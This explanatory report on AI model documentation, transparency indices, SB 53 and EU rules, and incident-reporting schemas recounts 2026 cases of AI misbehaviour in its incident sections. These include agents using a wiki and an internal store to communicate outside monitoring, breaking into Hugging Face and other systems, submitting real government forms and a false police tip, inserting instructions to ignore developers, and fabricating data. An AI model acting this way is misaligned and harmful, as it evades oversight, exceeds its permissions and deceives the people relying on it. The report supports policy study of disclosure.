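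The tracker's coverage is uneven. The cheating benchmark includes only 20 models, and Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also keeps its questions private because tests can lose their meaning once developers train on them, so readers must trust its choice of questions and its scoring. The tracker also can't show how a company trained a model or how a version used only by the company's staff behaves. Transluce will be able to examine at least one such model at OpenAI, but its agreement prevents it from publishing what it finds.

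## Model documentation formats

Developers have had about eight years to settle on a common way of describing AI models. The theory predicts that they would share headings and fill in the fields that help sell a model, but omit unwelcome information unless someone made them include it. They do omit unwelcome information, but they have not agreed on headings, which is more surprising.

### From model cards to system cards

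In 2018, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a structured summary they wanted developers to publish for each trained model. Their paper appeared in conference proceedings in January 2019. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a model card covers the model's intended use, performance, limitations and evaluation settings.

Developers later extended the idea from models to whole products. A chatbot combines a model with filters, tools and standing instructions, which can make the same model safer or more dangerous. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, which describes these parts together. Frontier developers now usually publish a long system card with each major model.

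The use of model cards has spread far beyond the largest companies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, had a card, with a median length of 238 words. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found about the same share in documentation collected from the site in December 2025, when 753,881 of about 2.3 million models had no card.

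Many of the cards contain very little. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that the two most frequent words across all the cards, excluding common ones such as "the" and "more", were "information" and "needed". This is probably because Hugging Face's standard template prints "More Information Needed" wherever an author leaves a field blank.

The same study compared the cards' headings with a draft template that a NIST consortium wrote as a possible basis for an ISO standard. A card passed if a quarter of any one heading matched a heading in the template. Only 54% of the cards for 39 very popular models and 35% of 92 cards for more typical models passed this lenient test. The draft dates from September 2025, so few authors could have followed it, but the low scores suggest that they had not converged on these headings independently.

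*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards. Advice on using a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

Frontier developers' documents also differ. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety tests, Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 included studies of the model's welfare.

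This counts against the prediction that common headings would spread without pressure, unless readers gain little from them. Readers may now gain less than they used to. Mamirov and colleagues built software that uses language models to search a developer's scattered documents and score what it finds, and scoring 50 models cost less than $3. A customer with such a tool hardly needs two companies to use the same headings, so *b* in the threshold formula, the benefit of each additional adopter, may be close to zero.

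However, software can't recover information that a developer never wrote down. The 50 models lost about three-quarters of the available points for tests of deceptive behaviour. Poor searching may explain some of those losses, but *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) also cites a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

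The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best record of how companies' disclosures have changed over time. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it three times. It gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers gathered public information |
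| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers gathered information on six |

The rise in 2024 occurred largely because the researchers requested reports from companies, which then published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This is evidence that some omissions were due to neglect, and that a request from someone who publishes a ranking is enough to correct them.

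The fall in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers made the index stricter and changed most of its indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept nine indicators unchanged, made 36 by modifying, splitting or merging earlier ones, and added 55 new ones. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing less than before.

Other evidence does suggest that companies became less open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six or fewer, and IBM rose to 95, the highest score in any edition.

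Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes these differences mainly to each company's priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can demand paperwork before they sign a contract. This gives their suppliers a commercial reason to be open. Customers' demands can't be the whole explanation, though, because Amazon, which the index also classes as focused on businesses, scored only in the middle.

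The choice of template also affects which companies look open. In studies published the same month, xAI tied for last place in the index with 14 out of 100 but scored about 80% in *AI Transparency Atlas*, among the best results. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, while the index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to data, computing power and other inputs. A company with thorough safety documentation that discloses nothing about its data can therefore score well on the Atlas and badly on the index.

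Training data remains the part of model documentation that developers complete least. No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Even developers that let anyone download their models withhold details about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Disclosure can be expensive because a list of sources may help copyright owners sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025.

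### Three official templates

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. Providers use the form to record the model's architecture, size, licence and intended uses, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Different entries go to the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model. The code encourages providers to publish the information but doesn't require it.

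California's law, SB 53, requires two public documents. A transparency report describes a model, and a framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risks.

The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD hosts for the G7, is a voluntary questionnaire about a company's practices. Most answers are free text, so two companies can answer every question without giving comparable information. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer on data quality describes filters for harmful and personal material but names no dataset. OpenAI answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. The OECD is now inviting developers to join a pilot of version 2.0, with comparability as one of its aims.

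| Field | EU Model Documentation Form | SB 53 documents | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types, sources and selection | No field | How the company promotes quality and protects intellectual property |
| Risk assessments | No field, but the most capable models need a separate safety report | Large developers summarise assessments and results | Description of methods |
| Outside evaluators | No field, but the separate report covers them | Large developers state how far outsiders took part | Whether and how the company uses outside experts |
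| Readers | Authorities and companies that build on the model | The public, with redactions | The public |

Even if a developer completes all three formats, a customer may still be unable to compare its training data with a rival's. The EU form has the most detailed questions about data, but developers don't have to publish their answers, and California's public reports have no field for data.

### What California requires

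California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first state law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million (FPF, *California's SB 53*).

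California's AI safety law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, listing its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a framework, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these summaries as quarterly. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents.

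Developers used system cards and model cards voluntarily before the law required transparency reports. The law firm ZwillGen explains that either card can serve as the required report, and that developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Developers still choose their own tests and risk thresholds, and much of the detail. The law then holds them to what they wrote, which gives them a reason to write cautiously. Suppose one company, Alder, promises to delay any model that exceeds a stated score on a cyberattack test, while another, Birch, promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release models above that score, only Alder has clearly broken its promise.

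California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in that group. A single fine is therefore unlikely to deter a company with much to gain, although the publicity might.

Violations of SB 53 are also hard to detect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A small fine with a low chance of detection is a weak deterrent, so what developers put in their documentation depends largely on their conscience and concern for their reputation.

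*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026, is more favourable but identifies a similar gap. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that lets companies design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also treats how detailed companies' frameworks must be as a question the state has yet to settle. After its first year, SB 53 had done more to establish which documents companies must publish than what a good one should contain.

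### Similar laws in other states

New York and Illinois have followed California's model. Illinois also requires independent verification of key disclosures, which addresses ARI's main objection. Neither OpenAI in July 2026 nor the Carnegie report in November listed Massachusetts among the states with similar laws.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), urged other states to pass laws that "mirror one another" and so create a "de facto national standard". Each law would be compulsory within its own state, but the national standard would depend on states copying one another. Developers would save money because one set of documents could satisfy every state. As with any coordination standard, the benefit comes from matching, but here legislatures have to match their laws.

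Lehane also supports independent audits. The reporting game explains why a developer might ask for checks on itself. Both companies earn more when both report fully, so each would welcome a penalty that bound them both, even though each would gain by cheating without one. OpenAI's support for audits is consistent with an obligation standard, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept the same audits if its rivals were exempt.

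### One document for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary of the safety framework under the EU code, though neither set of rules calls for a combined document. OpenAI likewise treats the EU's "Safety and Security Model Report" and California's "Transparency Report" as two names for the same record, and publishes details of its assessments in system cards.

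OpenAI's framework combines parts of the California and EU regimes. Its definition of severe harm includes California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its four risk categories match the EU code's: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days and to assess the whole framework at least once a year. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

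If two separate documents cost $300,000 each and a combined one costs $400,000, OpenAI saves $200,000 by combining them, whatever its rivals do. Any rival that operates in both places has the same reason to combine its documents and would start from the same definitions and categories. Legal duties can therefore produce a common format without any law prescribing it or developers negotiating it. OpenAI's framework shows how this could happen, but one company's document isn't enough to show that the industry has converged.

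The legal categories don't guarantee much content. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control. It sets none for harmful manipulation, which it calls "exploratory" and thinks it may address better by monitoring after release. It also says it "may" seek advice from outside experts, which doesn't commit it to doing so.

OpenAI describes practices that go beyond legal requirements in a separate Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal document. Readers need both documents to understand how the company makes decisions. The legal document is easier to compare with a rival's, but it may contain less of the important information.

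### Anthropic's August risk report

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's public account with its private one. METR could for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, because Anthropic gave it the private version and other internal data. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

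The public wording was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it omitted how close the figure was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about it. SB 53 prohibits both false and materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator who had read only the public report would have had no reason to investigate.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. The main shortcoming of Anthropic's report was therefore that it understated the acceleration.

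METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. However, the redactions also mean that readers must take METR's judgement largely on trust. Anthropic made no redactions when METR reviewed the misalignment section of the same report.

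On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic thus accepted the practical consequence of crossing the threshold without agreeing that its July models had already crossed it.

The same report included facts that Anthropic could have been tempted to hide. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and discloses an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) for chemical and biological risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. He considered the report moderately good news, provided that Anthropic was not omitting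 the worst.

These disclosures count against the prediction that developers will leave unwelcome fields empty unless forced to fill them in. They don't refute it, because Anthropic was under some pressure. It had committed to periodic risk reports and knew that outsiders might check them. In May, after reviewing the February report, METR (2026) had expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

### Audit Cards

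Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a template for recording the conditions of an assessment such as METR's. An audit card identifies the evaluators and their expertise, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also gives the reasons for their methods, their assumptions and the limits of their findings. An entry for the invented model Alder-3 might read:

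Rowan Labs, which Alder chose and paid, tested the public version of Alder-3 for ten days without access to training records. Alder could redact confidential material and removed two paragraphs. Nobody outside Rowan reviewed the results.

The card doesn't have to be a separate document, and a developer could add the same information to a system card.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. They graded only the reporting, so a report that admitted and justified a lack of outside review could get full marks for that feature. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations, at 1.30, and on what the evaluators tested, at 1.25.

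Access averaged 0.35, and integrity, which covers how evaluators were chosen and paid, averaged 0.15. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access, and only three gave any about integrity. Scores were inconsistent even within one company, with Google DeepMind's four documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

Developers have a reason to omit these conditions, because readers will trust a good result less if they learn that the company chose, paid and restricted its evaluators. But reports by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also scored zero for integrity, although neither organization sells the models it tests. Some of the omissions were probably made out of habit, and a standard set of headings could easily correct those.

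An evaluator can fill in most of an audit card without waiting for its competitors if its contract lets it describe the terms. METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. If it had not, readers of its November assessment could not have known how much evidence was missing.

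## Incident reporting schemas

Model cards and audit cards describe planned work, while an incident report describes something that went wrong, often where only the developer could see it. The theory therefore predicts that developers will agree on categories for incidents long before they reliably report them. Events in 2026 mostly match this prediction, although developers published more bad news without a legal duty than the theory would suggest.

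### What a report costs, and who gains

Suppose ten developers each have one embarrassing incident a year that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Publishing it costs a developer $2 million in legal claims and lost sales. The lesson is worth $500,000 to each of the other nine, who can fix the same weakness. If all ten publish, each gains $4.5 million from the others' reports and loses $2 million from its own, for a net gain of $2.5 million. But any one of them can save $2 million by not publishing, and it still learns from the others' reports.

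A shared reporting form doesn't change these incentives. The ten companies could quickly agree on a severity scale, but agreeing on which events to report would be harder because a broad definition commits all of them to filing more reports.

Fines could make up the difference, but they would have to be large. By the penalty condition, a developer with a 5% chance of being caught needs to face a $40 million fine before it reports an embarrassing incident that would cost it $2 million to disclose. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even if the state caught every offender. Alternatively, if a confidential channel cut the cost of reporting to $100,000, a $2 million fine would be enough at the same 5% chance. A reward for reporting worth more than $100,000 would then make fines unnecessary.

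Much of the burden of reporting is legal. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew.

### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents began using it in 2026 to communicate with each other. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports roughly 18,000.

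The public learned of this from four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on Friday 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged on Saturday that it had not disclosed the episode. It denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, and wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

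### Four schemas compared

Four schemas for reporting AI incidents already existed, two of them with deadlines:

| Schema | Main fields | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | 29 criteria covering the event, the harm, the people affected and the AI system | Each country decides | Each country decides | Each country decides |
| AI Incident Database | Date, description, alleged developer and deployer, those harmed, links to sources | Anyone may submit an alleged harm or near-harm | None | The database's editors, who publish it |
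| EU code of practice | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response, root cause | A serious incident involving a signatory's model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Date, reason the event qualifies, plain description, whether it involved internal use | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |

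The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* in 2025. The framework standardises the format of reports and lets each country set its own duties, so a government can adopt it without imposing any duties on developers. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident.

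The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened in 2020 and depends mainly on news stories and other public accounts. The OECD has a similar monitor that uses software to classify press reports. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, classes the deletions as an incident because the harm had already occurred. Both catalogues can sort events into common categories without help from developers, but they miss events that never become public.

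The EU code's deadlines start when a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

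SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

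New York and Illinois also require incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A developer operating in both states could follow the shorter deadline everywhere, but it would still have to check each incident against each state's definition.

### Did anyone have to report the wiki?

Under the OECD framework, the wiki episode was probably a hazard, because it caused little measurable harm but showed agents acting outside their instructions in a way that could cause harm elsewhere. That classification set no deadline for reporting the episode and did not specify who should receive a report. Anyone could have submitted it to the AI Incident Database, though OpenAI had no duty to do so, and the database's editors would then have had to decide whether it was a near-harm.

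OpenAI signed the EU code, so it would have had to report a serious incident to the AI Office. But filling an abandoned website with posts hardly counts as serious harm to property, and writing on a wiki that lets visitors edit its pages is not obviously a cybersecurity breach. The Next Web concludes that the episode does not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

SB 53 probably didn't require a report either. The loss-of-control category doesn't apply because nobody was hurt. The deception category is the closest fit, since agents that exchange messages on an outside website may escape their developer's monitoring. But it applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

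If OpenAI learned of the posts on 14 August, three weeks before the researchers published, and the episode had met either law's definition with a 15-day deadline, the authorities would have had a report by 29 August. As it was, OpenAI could keep quiet without clearly breaking a rule.

OpenAI was therefore largely right that no clear standard covered this kind of event. It had treated the posts as a research finding, an example of misalignment similar to those it had already described publicly. The lack of a standard meant that OpenAI had no duty to report the posts, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't disclose them, because a company can publish an account of an incident without a standard form. Anthropic had done so on 30 July, when it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

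The US government soon published a definition that fits the wiki much better. In mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) It counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

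That definition came about six weeks after the first public report of the wiki, which suggests that defining categories was never the main obstacle. The document's ten practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but all ten are voluntary. It also leaves a severity scale for incidents to future work, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing among the areas that need more work. *Trust but Verify* includes how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

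### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI handled another incident differently. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had infiltrated its systems. Five days later, the two companies issued a joint statement identifying OpenAI's models as the source.

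Companies have dealt with break-ins for decades, and OpenAI followed an ordinary security procedure. It also had less choice about disclosure, because Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate and tell its users, and had already published before OpenAI's name became public. The wiki, by contrast, had been dormant for years, so nobody was likely to complain. The quick statement in July is therefore weak evidence that developers volunteer bad news.

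The break-in fits the EU code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. It did not fall under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrow scope a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. OpenAI had already suffered much of the embarrassment, so a duty that also bound its rivals would now do it relatively little harm.

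The consequences also showed other developers that an incident can lead to legal action. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and in November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably conclude that the next incident should stay private if possible.

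### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki findings appeared, OpenAI published a voluntary process for disclosing misalignment. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the definition of misalignment as AI models or agents having goals or taking actions that diverge from human intentions and values. This is much broader than the definitions in the EU code and SB 53 because it requires neither harm nor a security breach.

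The process starts when any employee flags a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

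OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers disagree. OpenAI favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

In the wiki incident, the publication date would have depended on the choice of track. If an employee had flagged the posts on 14 August and the 12-day target had run from then, OpenAI would have published by 1 September, three days before the researchers did. But the wiki belonged to a third party, and if OpenAI had judged the case complex, it would have gone on the track without a fixed target. The framework might therefore not have set a date for the incident that prompted it.

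OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family added instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, including instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models aimed to hide mistakes, invent missing historical data and conceal mismatches between versions of a source.
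- A model searched public code for leaked access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it couldn't get the earnings data it needed, it made up the figures.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites on two occasions without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

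The earliest of these events happened in October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI may not have noticed it until much later. A deadline that starts when someone flags a case doesn't limit how long the case goes unnoticed.

Several of these reports are evidence against the theory. Outsiders had little chance of discovering what a model wrote in its own summaries or in an internal software store, and no law clearly required OpenAI to reveal it. OpenAI still reported it, taking on the burden described in the earlier example and letting its rivals learn from the incidents.

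The timing weakens this evidence, however. OpenAI had just been caught not disclosing the wiki, and several states were already demanding evidence about Hugging Face. Under that scrutiny, publishing six reports may have harmed the company less than continued suspicion would have. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". A steady flow of equally awkward reports after the attention fades would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

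### Have other developers followed?

Anthropic also publishes incidents. It disclosed three cases in July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September, a week before OpenAI's framework appeared. In each case, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems after a faulty set-up connected a test to the internet.

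The fourth case shows that a willing reporter can still miss incidents. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, one of which contained an incident from January. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else as serious.

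A developer trying to avoid bad news would not have searched so widely. The reporting duties in California and the EU start only when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. This gives a less willing company a reason not to look, as Dranove and Jin found in other markets.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further types of behaviour:

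- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but withheld the names of the organisations and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

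In one case that Hoefer recounts, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

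Anthropic has adopted a similar practice but not OpenAI's format. It sorts incidents into its own categories, so adding them to OpenAI's six incidents would not give a meaningful total. It also describes an effort to publish standalone reports more often, which is a looser commitment than a deadline in business days. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

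The White House may be the first to settle how AI incidents are reported. After Anthropic's October report, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government.

### CVE and the numbering of software flaws

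Software security has had a common system for identifying flaws since 1999. Before then, two security products could list the same flaw under different names, and a customer who owned both had to work out whether the listings described one problem or two. David Mann and Steven Christey, of the US non-profit MITRE, proposed a shared list of vulnerabilities, now known as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The first version had 321 entries, and by 2024 the programme was adding about 40,000 a year.

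A person who finds a flaw asks an authorised organisation, often the software's maker, for an identifier. The organisation reserves a number and publishes it with a short description and the affected versions. Heartbleed, a widespread flaw that exposed data from web servers, has the number CVE-2014-0160. The same number can appear in security scanners, software updates and news reports, so customers can search for it and check whether they have installed the right fix.

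CVE spread for the reasons the threshold formula suggests. A company can add a CVE number to its existing records without giving up its own name for the flaw, so adopting the system takes almost no effort. Each product that uses the numbers makes them more useful to everyone else. The system still needs a sponsor. The US government funds it under a contract that came within a day of expiring in April 2025 before officials extended it.

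An identifier doesn't oblige a software maker to reveal a flaw, and the maker can still fix it quietly. The main reason to disclose it is that an outside researcher may find the same flaw and publish it. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Identifiers spread long before the EU imposed this duty, as one would expect if numbering flaws is a coordination standard but reporting them is not.

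OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* covers technical flaws in products such as the ChatGPT app but excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and false statements. The behaviour of the agents on the wiki therefore can't get a CVE number under this policy.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

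The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA could take away the licences of those who reported their own mistakes. The FAA concluded that a neutral organisation would get more reports, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting and analysing them. NASA has since received about two million reports, mostly from pilots and air traffic controllers.

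A pilot who has broken a rule can send NASA an account, and NASA returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name as proof of filing. It removes identifying details before it adds the account to a public database. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of the violation in another way, it will normally waive the penalty, provided that the pilot:

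- filed within ten days
- did not break the rule deliberately
- had the necessary qualifications and competence
- has not had another violation in the previous five years

This supports the prediction that protection can bring in reports that a form alone would not. Pilots face no fine for failing to send NASA a report, but the protection has value only because the FAA punishes violations, so the system depends on enforcement. Airlines must separately report accidents to the government and can't keep them confidential.

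AI developers would currently gain less than pilots do from immunity for reporting incidents. Few rules govern how their models behave in testing, so a promise to waive penalties would be worth little. Protection from private lawsuits might be worth more. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous, combined information from them. But SB 53 does not give companies the kind of immunity that pilots receive.

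Anonymity is also harder in AI than in aviation, because only a few companies train frontier models, while hundreds of thousands of Americans have pilot's licences. Anyone who follows the industry could probably guess the source of an anonymous report about thousands of agents on a wiki. A confidential channel might work better for individual engineers than for companies, because one employee among thousands is much harder to identify.

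### Standard reports for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, et al., 2025) draws on software security to propose a standard report for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems. The report includes the system and its version, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates, and an estimate of how serious and widespread its effects are. Some flaws are harder to reproduce than ordinary software bugs because a model may misbehave only once in a hundred attempts.

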